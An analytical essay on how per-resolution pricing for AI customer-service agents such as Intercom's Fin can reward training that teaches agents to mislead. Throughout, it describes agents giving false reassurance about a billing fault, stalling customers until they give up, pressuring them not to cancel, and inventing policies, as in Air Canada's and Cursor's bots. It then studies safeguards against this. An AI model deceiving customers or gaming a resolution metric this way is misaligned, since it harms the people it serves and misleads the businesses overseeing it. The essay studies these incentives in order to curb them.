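Aisling O'Reilly, Intercom's head of pricing, told Stripe that "the entire company is now focused on driving resolution rates". According to *Intercom's decisive bet on AI* (Poyar, 2025), increases in Fin's resolution rate directly raise revenue, which gives the research team a strong motive to pursue them. Eggemeier has said that "the only metric that matters in customer service is resolution" (*Zendesk Launches Resolution Platform*, Smart Customer Service).

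McCabe goes further and argues that revenue per customer is a better benchmark for AI than any test score, because it shows whether the model is doing real economic work. The billing fault is a counterexample, because training the agent to give the false reply raises the vendor's revenue from these conversations while far fewer customers get help.

According to Chargebee, however, Intercom had been tracking resolutions long before Fin existed, and that was one reason it could charge for them. An earlier Intercom product was called Resolution Bot. The measure therefore partly led to the pricing, which then tied Intercom's revenue to a number it already tracked.

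It is also well documented that Intercom uses the measure to choose between versions of Fin. In May 2025, McCabe said that about 200 live tests had gone into Fin. Intercom's Fergal Reid said in *The Customer Service Revolution*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the company relies on live tests because models that do well on past conversations sometimes underperform with real customers. These tests can detect a gain of a tenth of a percentage point, which at two million conversations a week is worth $1,980 a week at the list price, or about $103,000 a year. A two-point gain is worth about $2.1 million a year, easily enough to justify another test.

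The evidence about training itself is patchier. Intercom has confirmed training on predicted resolutions for some parts of Fin, but has not confirmed it for Apex. Sierra writes that it keeps optimising its agents after a business deploys them, and that its pricing model builds in this commitment. That is the most explicit statement by a vendor that the price drives the optimisation, but Sierra doesn't say whether it changes a model's weights or rewrites instructions. Zendesk advertises a "Resolution Learning Loop" on a platform trained on roughly 20 billion ticket interactions. The loop could involve outcome rewards, or only find missing help articles.

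No vendor has disclosed that it would train differently if it charged another way, and some companies train on customers' reactions without billing for them. OpenAI, for example, added users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's reward although nobody paid it per thumbs-up. Charging by outcome therefore probably strengthens a motive that vendors already have. Researchers could estimate by how much if they compared vendors that charge by outcome with similar ones that charge by seat, but they would need information about training that vendors keep private.

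Once a vendor trains its agent on the number of resolutions, its accounts don't show where the extra resolutions came from. Suppose one in 100 of the million conversations is about the billing fault. Training the agent to give the false reply then adds about 5,430 resolutions, worth $5,376 to the vendor. That is more than a quarter of the two-point gain, and the vendor receives the same 99 cents for each as it does when the agent really resets a password.

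### A price below cost

When Intercom launched Fin, each resolution cost the company about $1.20 and brought in $0.99, according to TBPN Digest. Despite the loss, Intercom wanted Fin to resolve more conversations because, as O'Reilly told Chargebee, Intercom's costs depend on how many conversations Fin takes part in, whether or not it resolves them.

If ρ is the resolution rate and c is the cost of running one conversation, the vendor's profit per conversation is

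profit = 0.99ρ − c.

Poyar puts Fin's initial resolution rate at about 25 percent. If the $1.20 came from spreading the cost of all conversations over the resolved ones, each conversation cost about 30 cents. Intercom was then losing about 5 cents per conversation and would break even at a resolution rate of about 30 percent. At the 56 percent that Fin had reached by May 2025, it would have made about 25 cents per conversation even if running the models had become no cheaper. The show notes to The Cognitive Revolution credit both better resolution rates and cheaper models for making the price profitable. (All these figures come from Intercom or from people reporting what it told them.)

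An extra resolution earns the vendor 99 cents whether the vendor is making a profit or a loss. Pricing below cost makes improvement more urgent, because the vendor has to raise its resolution rate or cut its costs before investors lose patience. A company with income from other products, as Intercom had, can wait longer than a start-up.

Cutting costs affects customers too. Suppose the vendor pays 5 cents each time the agent checks the shop's payment records before answering. Under an outcome price, the check pays for itself only if it raises the chance of a resolution by more than about five percentage points. If customers believe the temporary-hold story almost as often as they accept a true explanation, the check loses money. For the same reason, the vendor doesn't want the agent to drag out a hopeless conversation, which is good for the customer. The vendor would also pay for the check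 under a per-seat or fixed fee. Under a token price, the business would pay for it, and the vendor would be glad to sell it.

### Whose interests the price aligns

Vendors say outcome-based pricing aligns their interests with their customers', and they have a good case. A business that pays by seat or token pays even if the agent doesn't work. When it pays by outcome, the vendor takes most of that risk and still has a reason to improve the agent after the contract is signed. In Zendesk's press release for the November plans, an IDC analyst praises the alignment between cost and value.

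Fin's record supports the argument up to a point. Its reported resolution rate rose from about 25 percent at launch to 56 percent in May 2025, and Intercom now claims 76 percent. On the podcast, Reid attributed only a few points of the gain to better language models. Most of it came from finding and ranking the right help articles, improving instructions and redesigning the steps that Fin follows. These are mostly honest ways to raise the count. The count includes customers who left silently, so some of the rise may not reflect solved problems, but steering is unlikely to account for much of it.

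Still, charging by outcome aligns only the interests of the two companies that sign the contract. O'Reilly told Stripe that "for us to win, our users have to win", and those users are businesses. Their customers don't negotiate the definition of a resolution, never see the bill and usually don't know which vendor is involved.

The following calculations show how much that can matter, assuming that the vendor charges $0.99 for a resolution and $10 for a saved cancellation, that an extra subscriber costs the business nothing to serve, and that no customer switches to a competitor.

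| What happens | Vendor | Business | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds the duplicate $60 charge | +$0.99 | −$0.99 | Loses nothing |
| The customer gives up on the refund | +$0.99 | +$59.01 | −$60 |
| A member who came to cancel accepts a $12 monthly price and uses the service for six months | +$10 | +$62 | Gets a service worth paying for |
| A member who came to cancel stays for six months at $20 and never uses the service | +$10 | +$110 | −$120 |

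The vendor earns the same whether or not the customer is helped. The business, whose interests the price is supposed to serve, does better in the rows where the customer loses. A business that cares about its customers, or expects unhelped customers to leave, will value those rows less.

In some disputes, the business and the customer are on the same side. If the vendor charges for customers who gave up and then phoned, the business pays both the vendor and the employee who takes the call. Businesses are likely to complain about those charges, and vendors have tightened some rules in ways that address such complaints. Neither company has the same reason to complain when a customer gives up on $60 and doesn't phone.

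### What happens when people are paid by results

TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* reports that Zendesk's head of product, Shashi Upadhyay, recommends thinking of AI agents as "a unit of labor". Economists have studied for decades what happens when employers pay for labour by results.

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose a support employee divides the day between closing tickets and checking that answers are right, and an hour of either is equally tiring. If the employer pays a bonus for closed tickets and nothing for accuracy, the employee loses bonus pay for every hour spent on accuracy, so in the simplest version of the model the employee stops checking answers. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without extra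 pay, so an employer who needs both tasks done may do better with a fixed wage, even though closed tickets are easy to count.

The model doesn't fit an AI agent very well. A language model doesn't get tired, and being accurate doesn't take effort away from closing tickets. The two goals conflict only when a false reply closes more tickets than a true one.

The theory fits the vendor better. Intercom has a limited number of engineers, so looking for false reassurance leaves them less time for raising the resolution rate. Fin's unpaid work is another example. O'Reilly acknowledges that Fin does valuable things that Intercom doesn't charge for, such as clarifying a question and sending the customer to the right employee. Intercom now bills for some handoffs, which is one remedy the theory suggests, since it gives the vendor a reason to do them well too.

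In *Misselling through Agents* (2009), Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani model a salesperson who must both find customers and advise them on whether the product is suitable. A commission large enough to motivate the search for customers also tempts the salesperson to sell to people the product doesn't suit. The firm could reduce the commission, but then it would find fewer customers. It weighs the expected cost of unsuitable sales against the cost of motivating its staff, so it may knowingly tolerate some unsuitable sales.

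Firms tolerate some bad sales from salespeople on commission because the commission motivates them to work. An AI sales agent doesn't need that motivation, but its vendor does need a motive to build a good agent. A business could therefore pay the vendor for sales while the vendor trains the agent only on the quality of its answers. This separation isn't possible with a human salesperson, who both earns the commission and gives the advice. However, an ordinary outcome contract doesn't require the vendor to keep payment and training separate.

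The best-known case of sales targets going wrong is Wells Fargo, an American bank that pressed branch staff to sell extra accounts and cards to existing customers. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, fined the bank $100 million, and another federal regulator and the city of Los Angeles obtained $85 million more. According to the Bureau, the bank's own analysis found that employees had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. The bank dismissed roughly 5,300 employees over the practice. In 2017 it raised its estimate to as many as 3.5 million accounts, and in 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations.

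Only about 85,000 of the 1.5 million deposit accounts had incurred fees, which totaled roughly $2 million. The targets no longer served the bank or its customers, yet the practice continued for years. Managers kept relying on a count whose errors hurt the business, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a business's self-interest will expose a bad count.

The Wells Fargo case can't show how much of the misconduct the targets caused, because there was no comparable group of branches without them. The bank's employees also feared for their jobs and knew they were opening accounts nobody had asked for, whereas an AI agent has no job to lose and can learn to give a false reply after first giving one by mistake. Some employees reported the misconduct, a warning that an agent in training doesn't provide.

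Other differences favour AI agents. A vendor has a transcript of everything its agent wrote, whereas no one recorded most conversations at a bank counter. The vendor can also correct every copy of the agent with one update, while Wells Fargo had to deal with thousands of employees one at a time. But a fault in training also reaches every business that uses the agent at about the same time.

### What might hold a vendor back

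The threat of losing the contract ought to be a strong restraint. A business with 15,000 conversations a month and a resolution rate of 67 percent pays Intercom about $119,000 a year. If the billing fault accounts for one conversation in 100, training the agent to give the false reply brings in about $970 more a year. A vendor would lose money on this if doing so raised the yearly chance of losing the contract by even one percentage point.

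But training can produce false replies without anyone choosing them, because the reward doesn't include the risk to the contract. The vendor may learn about a false reply only when the business does. The threat of losing the contract gives vendors a reason to look for such faults, but how strong a reason depends on how likely businesses are to find them. A business sees its bill, its resolution rate and its complaints, and a customer who believes that a charge will correct itself won't complain.

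According to the outline of an interview by GTMnow, a newsletter about selling software, Intercom put a million-dollar guarantee behind Fin's results. A guarantee like this gives the business buying Fin some protection, but if it covers resolution rates, it also gives Intercom another reason to raise them.

Reputation is a weaker restraint, because customers usually see only the business's name. A shopper misled by an agent will blame the shop, which may not trace the problem to its vendor. Trust in the industry is already low. ITPro cites a survey in which more than two-thirds of customers lacked confidence in how businesses use generative AI to deal with them, and half found that the exchanges didn't work. McCabe complains that cheap agents spoil the reputation of the good ones. That is probably true, and it means that a vendor whose agent misleads people bears only a small part of the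 damage.

Competition would protect customers if vendors competed on how well their agents treat customers, but the figure vendors advertise most is the resolution rate. Intercom claims an average of 76 percent, and Eggemeier told Tutova that AI agents resolve 80 to 90 percent of interactions at Zendesk's most advanced customers. Businesses that choose the vendor with the highest rate give vendors the same incentive as charging by outcome does, even vendors that charge by the seat. One lesson Poyar drew from talking to Intercom's co-founder Des Traynor was that the winning vendors will teach buyers how to evaluate AI products. If so, vendors will help choose the measure on which they compete. Salesforce also agreed in June 2026 to buy Intercom for about $3.6 billion, which would leave one fewer independent competitor.

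Competition has improved billing in some places. Zendesk, for example, advertises its language-model check on resolutions as an advantage over rivals. Buyers can also ask for evidence beyond the resolution rate. Intercom's own research found that only 65 percent of the tickets human staff had marked as resolved were really resolved. McCabe cited the figure to argue, with some justification, that people are a poor standard for judging AI. The research also shows that Intercom can check whether a resolution was real, so a business could reasonably ask for the same check on Fin.

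Customers may become less likely to go quiet when a problem hasn't been solved. Eggemeier expects that exchanges between AI agents could make up most of Zendesk's interactions in 2027, as people send personal assistants to deal with companies. An assistant that checks the customer's bank account on the day a refund is due will write again if the money hasn't arrived, though under some vendors' rules that would be too late to affect the bill.

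## Ways to stop the metric from rewarding steering

An outcome metric can wrongly count a success when the customer gives up, is content because they believe something false, or has been pressured by the agent into a choice, such as keeping a subscription. The table shows how well nine safeguards address these failures.

| Safeguard | Customer gives up | Customer believes something false | Customer gives in to pressure |
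|---|---|---|---|
| Count only confirmed resolutions | Detects | Misses if the customer says thanks | Misses if the customer agrees to end the conversation |
| Deduct customers who return | Detects only if they try again | Detects if they find out in time | Detects if they reverse the choice in time |
| Wait longer before counting | Detects more of those who try again | Detects more | Detects more |
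| Check the business's records | Detects if the records show the problem | Detects false claims about the records | Misses, because the records show a valid choice |
| Have a second model judge the transcript | Detects some unanswered requests | Misses unless the conversation shows the truth | Detects pressure in the wording |
| Survey customers independently | Detects among those who reply | Detects once the customer knows | Detects if the customer regrets it |
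| Penalise complaints and refunds | Mostly misses | Detects if the customer finds out and objects | Detects if the customer objects |
| Penalise dishonesty in training | Misses | Detects if the grader has the facts | Misses pressure that uses true statements |
| Keep the billing metric out of training | Removes the reward in training | Removes the reward in training | Removes the reward in training |

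The last safeguard looks best, but it removes the reward only from training, and vendors also use outcomes to choose between versions of an agent.

### Repairing the billing-fault example

In the example of the billing fault that only the accounts team can fix, 60 of every 100 customers who heard the false reply left for good. The agent received an average reward of 0.6 for that reply and 0 for handing the customer over.

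Counting only confirmed resolutions lowers the reward for the false reply but doesn't remove it. If 35 percent of those 60 customers say the answer helped, the false reply earns 0.21, and handing over still earns 0. The agent could also learn to ask "Does that help?" right after promising a correction in five days, before the customer can know whether the correction will happen.

Deducting customers who return has a similar effect. Suppose the vendor waits for the next monthly statement before it counts a resolution, and 40 of the 60 see another $15 charge and write again. The reward for the false reply then falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and each update multiplies its odds by e^0.2, about 1.22, instead of 1.82. Training still favours the false reply, but the agent takes 15 updates instead of 5 to give it in half of these conversations.

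The wait must also last until the customer can discover the truth, which takes about five weeks for a monthly charge and more than a year for an annual renewal. A 72-hour rule would deduct almost none of the 40. A long wait delays the vendor's income and leaves the agent training on old conversations, so a vendor might sensibly set a different wait for each kind of request.

The vendor can reverse the order by crediting the agent for a correct handover or penalising the false reply. The table uses the same step size as before and starts with the false reply at 5 percent.

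| Reward rule | False reply earns | Handover earns | False replies after 10 updates | After 30 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0 | 95.5% | Nearly 100% |
| Deduct the 40 who return | 0.2 | 0 | 28% | 95.5% |
| Also credit a correct handover with 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3% | Almost none |
| Instead, penalise the false reply by 0.5 on average | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3% | Almost none |

Either a credit above 0.2 for handing over or an average penalty above 0.2 for false statements would stop the agent from lying. The two fixes differ if the agent can also keep asking for account details until 30 percent of customers give up for good. That reply contains no false statement, so it avoids the penalty and earns 0.3. With only the penalty, handing over earns 0, so the agent learns to wear customers down instead of lying to them. A credit of 0.5 for handing over beats both bad replies, as well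 as any other way of steering that earns less than 0.5, even if the vendor hasn't thought of it.

A vendor that relies on the average of 0.2 can set the credit too low. Suppose again that half the customers are trusting and half are wary, and that 90 percent of the trusting and 30 percent of the wary leave after the false reply. Among every 100 trusting customers, 54 of the 90 who leave later return, and among every 100 wary ones, 26 of the 30 do. On average 40 of every 60 still come back, but the false reply earns 0.36 with trusting customers and 0.04 with wary ones. A credit of 0.3 is above the average but below 0.36, so training would still slowly teach the agent to lie to trusting customers. The credit has to exceed what the false reply earns with the customers who are easiest to fool.

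Too large a credit for handovers teaches the agent to hand over problems it could sometimes solve. If it can solve some kind of problem 40 percent of the time, a credit of 0.5 teaches it to hand over every such case, each costing $6 of staff time. The business may prefer that, since employees solve more of them. Otherwise, the business can credit only the handovers that an employee marks as necessary.

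### Checking records and transcripts

Checking the business's records could fix the billing fault without any special credit. Suppose the vendor counts a success only if the $15 charge doesn't appear the next month, no matter who stopped it. The false reply then earns 0.1, because 10 percent of these customers persist until an employee helps them. Handing the customer over to an employee earns 0.95.

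Checking against records works only if the records are right. If the billing software still lists the cancelled service as active, the charge would look correct. The vendor would have to compare the charge with the cancellation request, which may be in another system. Records also don't show a problem with a customer's own router or why a customer chose store credit. An agent can take the right action and still misstate the rules to the customer, as Arora and colleagues reported from Uber.

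A second model that evaluates the transcript can detect an ignored request or a fourth retention offer to a customer who has said no three times. Like Zendesk's transcript check, it can't detect that a promised refund never arrived.

Suppose a judge flags a share d of false replies and wrongly flags a share f of handovers, and each flag costs the agent a penalty p. With returning customers deducted, the handover becomes the better reply when

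0.2 − d · p < −f · p, or (d − f) · p > 0.2.

A judge with access to the accounts might flag 80 percent of false replies and 2 percent of handovers, in which case any penalty above about 0.26 is enough. A judge with only the transcript might flag 10 percent of false replies and 5 percent of handovers, and the penalty would then have to exceed 4. If that judge also wrongly flags 5 percent of honest repairs, a penalty of 4 lowers the average reward for an honest repair by 0.2. No penalty is large enough if the judge flags false replies and handovers equally often.

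Even a judge that has the record makes mistakes. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, people reviewed GPT-5.1's labels on 60 conversations and rejected about 9 percent of the lies it had flagged. Regrading stored conversations from three models with other judges changed the measured rate of lying by 3 to 7 percentage points on average, and by as much as 20 in one case. The judges agreed on broader patterns, such as lies succeeding more often with trusting customers. So a vendor can compare two versions of an agent using the same judge more safely than it can promise a business that its agent lies in fewer than 2 percent of conversations.

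### Asking customers, and when to ask

A survey can reach silent customers, for whom any rule based on the conversation is a guess. An experiment by Liang and colleagues with 200 people showed that the survey's timing matters a great deal. Participants shopped with a chatbot trained on ratings given either at the end of the chat or once the outcome was known. They rated the chatbot on a five-point scale, learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the chatbot again, and could return what they had bought.

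| Chatbot trained on | Rating at the end of the chat | Rating after the outcome | Average benefit to the buyer | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings at the end of the chat | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A survey at the end of the chat would have found the two chatbots equally good, but a second survey after the product arrived would have shown which was worse. This is the best evidence that any of these measures works with real people, though the participants spent no money, the chatbots' answers were scripted, and the participants learned for certain whether the product met their requirement, which a real buyer may never do.

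Even a well-timed survey is slow. Suppose the shop with 420 assumed resolutions a month has a true failure rate of 15 percent. Estimating that rate to within five points takes about 196 replies. If one customer in five replies, the shop has to write to 980 people, which is more than two months of assumed resolutions. People who reply may also differ from those who don't. Billing faults make up one conversation in 100, so a random sample of 196 would contain about two. The shop would do better to sample separately the topics where the agent has the strongest incentive to give a false answer.

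The business or an outside firm should survey customers, because the vendor gains from favorable answers. Factual questions such as "Has the $15 charge stopped?" are better than "Were you satisfied?", which measures the customer's mood. Too few customers reply for the vendor to train on the survey directly, but the vendor could use a few thousand answers to correct the model that predicts resolutions.

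Complaints and refunds cost less to collect, but they come only from customers who notice a problem and object. A penalty for complaints can therefore teach an agent to keep misleading trusting customers while it treats wary ones well. It can also penalise the agent for giving bad news honestly. Suppose 20 percent of customers complain when the agent correctly refuses a refund, and 2 percent complain within the counting period when it falsely says that a refund is on its way. A penalty for every complaint would favour the false promise. The business can avoid this by penalising only the complaints it upholds after checking the facts, which takes staff time. If the same agent handles refunds, it can avoid a penalty on them by refusing them.

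### Penalties, filters and safety data in training

Several experiments have tried to train deception out of an agent. The clearest success comes from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In the main test, one language model plays a seller who wants a buyer, played by another model, to visit a house with five features. The researchers estimate the buyer's beliefs about each feature before and after the conversation and compare them with the truth. Their score, belief misalignment, rises when the buyer's beliefs move away from the facts. It can therefore detect an answer that misleads without stating anything false, such as "there's plenty of room for your car" about a house with a wide street and no garage.

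Belief misalignment correlated more strongly with people's ratings of deceptiveness (0.79) than a count of false statements did (0.61). The ratings came from 20 people reading 60 dialogues. The researchers then trained a small Llama model in several ways.

| Seller | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-trained model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate a filtered set of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
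| Trained for task success only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained to minimise misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The penalty cut misalignment by 78 percent, and the seller's success fell by about a quarter. It is hard to tell how much success the seller lost by being honest, because a seller trained only for success, by a different method, did no better than 0.40. Imitating filtered dialogues halved misalignment with almost no loss of success. But the researchers trained and tested on the same measure, with a simulated buyer and a short list of known facts. A shop has records of its stock and its customers' payments, but it would have to guess what each customer believes.

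*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also found a trade-off between honesty and sales when it adjusted a sales agent's internal activity as the agent wrote. The agent sold a product with known strengths and weaknesses over three rounds of conversation. Pushing it towards honesty generally lowered its sales score, and pushing it far towards dishonesty raised the score. The adjusted agent usually sold more at a given level of honesty than the alternatives did, but a vendor paid per sale would still have a reason to turn the honesty setting down.

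Rewarding the right result may work better than rewarding the absence of a lie. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, only one kind of training clearly reduced lying, by 11 percentage points. It rewarded a small model for delivering what the customer was owed. In one case, a customer whose charging station had arrived without its power adapter wanted a refund to a Visa card. The untrained model made up a rule that allowed only store credit. After training, it refunded the card. When the reward was instead for conversations in which a judge found no lie, the rate of lying went from 47 to 45 percent, which could be chance. That reward may have taught the model little because 70 percent of the untrained model's conversations already earned it.

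Filters did worse in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, who tried four versions in which GPT-4o-mini vetoed harmful conversations. One used a plain instruction, another a written list of principles, and a third a five-point scale of harm. The fourth also trained the model to avoid the vetoed replies. No version was clearly best. The veto stopped the booking assistant from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by questioning whether the trip was a good idea given the weather.

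Adding safety data to the training helped even less. Williams and colleagues mixed in two public collections of safety examples, which made up as much as 75 percent of the training data, and the harmful behaviour in their therapy conversations barely fell. The models still scored better on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a vendor that relied on such tests would have concluded that the remedy worked. Williams and colleagues advise testing on conversations like those in training, where the model learned the harmful behaviour, and only the vendor can easily do this.

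Telling the model to be truthful is the easiest measure, but it didn't stop the pitches in El and Zou's experiment from becoming less accurate. In the house-selling test, a large Llama model told to be truthful scored 0.75 for misalignment, worse than the small model without that instruction.

### Keeping the bill out of the reward

A vendor can charge for resolutions but train its agent on something else, such as graders' scores or the state of the business's records. This removes the direct incentive to steer, but it also discards useful information from outcomes. A warm apology that fixes nothing can fool a grader, but the customer would usually notice before long. The vendor can still use outcomes to flag conversations for review. If graders like a reply but customers who receive it keep coming back with the same problem, someone should read those conversations.

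A vendor that trains on graders' scores can easily bring the billing metric back by accident if it also rewards predicted resolutions, releases whichever version closes the most tickets, or rewrites the agent's instructions until the monthly figure rises. A business that wants to keep the agent's development separate from the billing metric needs to ask about all three.

Contracts can help by basing charges on better evidence. Cognizant proposes that when an outcome fails a required check, the billing software put the charge on hold, record the reason and leave a finance employee to approve or reject it. Customer disputes would go through the same process. Cognizant also suggests a trial period in which the new billing runs alongside the old before it takes effect.

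The vendor's bill can also depend on the survey's results. If the survey finds that 15 percent of assumed resolutions failed, the vendor could refund 15 percent of what it charged for them, or $62.37 in the earlier example of a month's bill. The more false replies the survey finds, the more money the vendor would lose. However, this protects customers only where the business also loses from the failure. Neither the vendor nor the business has the same reason to pay for a survey of members who stayed and never used the service, so for saved cancellations and sales the outside pressure has to come from the law.

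### The law as a cost

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the Commission's test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their choice. The Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead, so the law can cover a false reply that an agent learned by accident. States have similar laws, and PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that state attorneys general are using consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising law against AI products instead of waiting for new AI laws.

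Companies can face heavier penalties for making cancellation difficult. The Federal Trade Commission generally can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on deception, but it can for a first breach of the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires online sellers of subscriptions to offer a simple way to stop the charges. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling hard. The Commission also wrote a broader "click to cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the Commission had skipped a procedural step. An early draft of the rule would have required sellers to ask departing customers whether they wanted to hear an offer before making one. This would have applied directly to retention agents, but the Commission dropped it from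 the final version.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading statements, aggressive selling and leaving out information that a customer needs to decide. The ban on omissions could cover the agent that never mentions the vacuum cleaner's $25 filters. Buyers can also withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, and since June 2026 online sellers have had to provide a clearly visible withdrawal function.

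The EU's AI Act also bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of people's age, disability or difficult social or economic situation, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The ban applies only when significant harm is likely, so smaller cases, such as closing a ticket with false reassurance, mostly fall under ordinary consumer law.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority published guidance in March stating that consumer law applies to AI agents as it does to human staff, with fines of up to 10 percent of global turnover (Black, *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers*, 2026). It has recently fined companies for pressure selling, though on websites and not through AI agents. *CMA Uses New Consumer Powers To Fine Firms £6 Million* (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, 2026) reports a £4.8 million fine for a homeware supplier whose "flash deals" stayed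 available after the deadline, and a £1.2 million fine for Appliances Direct for similar countdown offers and for adding extras through pre-ticked boxes. An AI agent that tells a customer only two vacuum cleaners are left at this price is making much the same kind of claim. The homeware supplier didn't have to refund anyone, perhaps because the harm from false urgency is hard to measure, and that harm is also hard to capture in an outcome metric.

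PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts the best-known ruling on a service chatbot, in which a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 (then about US$600) in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about fares after a death in the family, and it told him he could claim the bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but regulators have since taken the same position. New Zealand's Commerce Commission said in November that businesses are responsible for what their chatbots say, including chatbots bought from an outside provider, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026).

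A new California rule is meant to help customers who give up. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, businesses must try to connect people stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call them back. The rule would make it harder for an agent to benefit from asking question after question, but it would not help a customer who believes a false reply and so has no reason to ask for a person.

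Few cases have applied these laws to what an AI agent told a customer. In August 2025, the Federal Trade Commission sued Air AI, which sells conversational sales agents, but over claims the company made to the small businesses buying them. The same year, the support bot for Cursor, a code editor, invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. Some users cancelled, and the company apologised.

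Private claims are therefore a weak deterrent when each customer loses little. Suppose one misled customer in 1,000 wins an award the size of Moffatt's. The expected cost of a false reply is then 60 cents, and the vendor earns about 59 cents from it at $0.99 per resolution, before any deductions. But the business pays the award, while the vendor keeps the fee. A contract can make the vendor reimburse awards and fines caused by its agent's false statements. The vendor would then have its own reason to penalize such statements in the agent's training.
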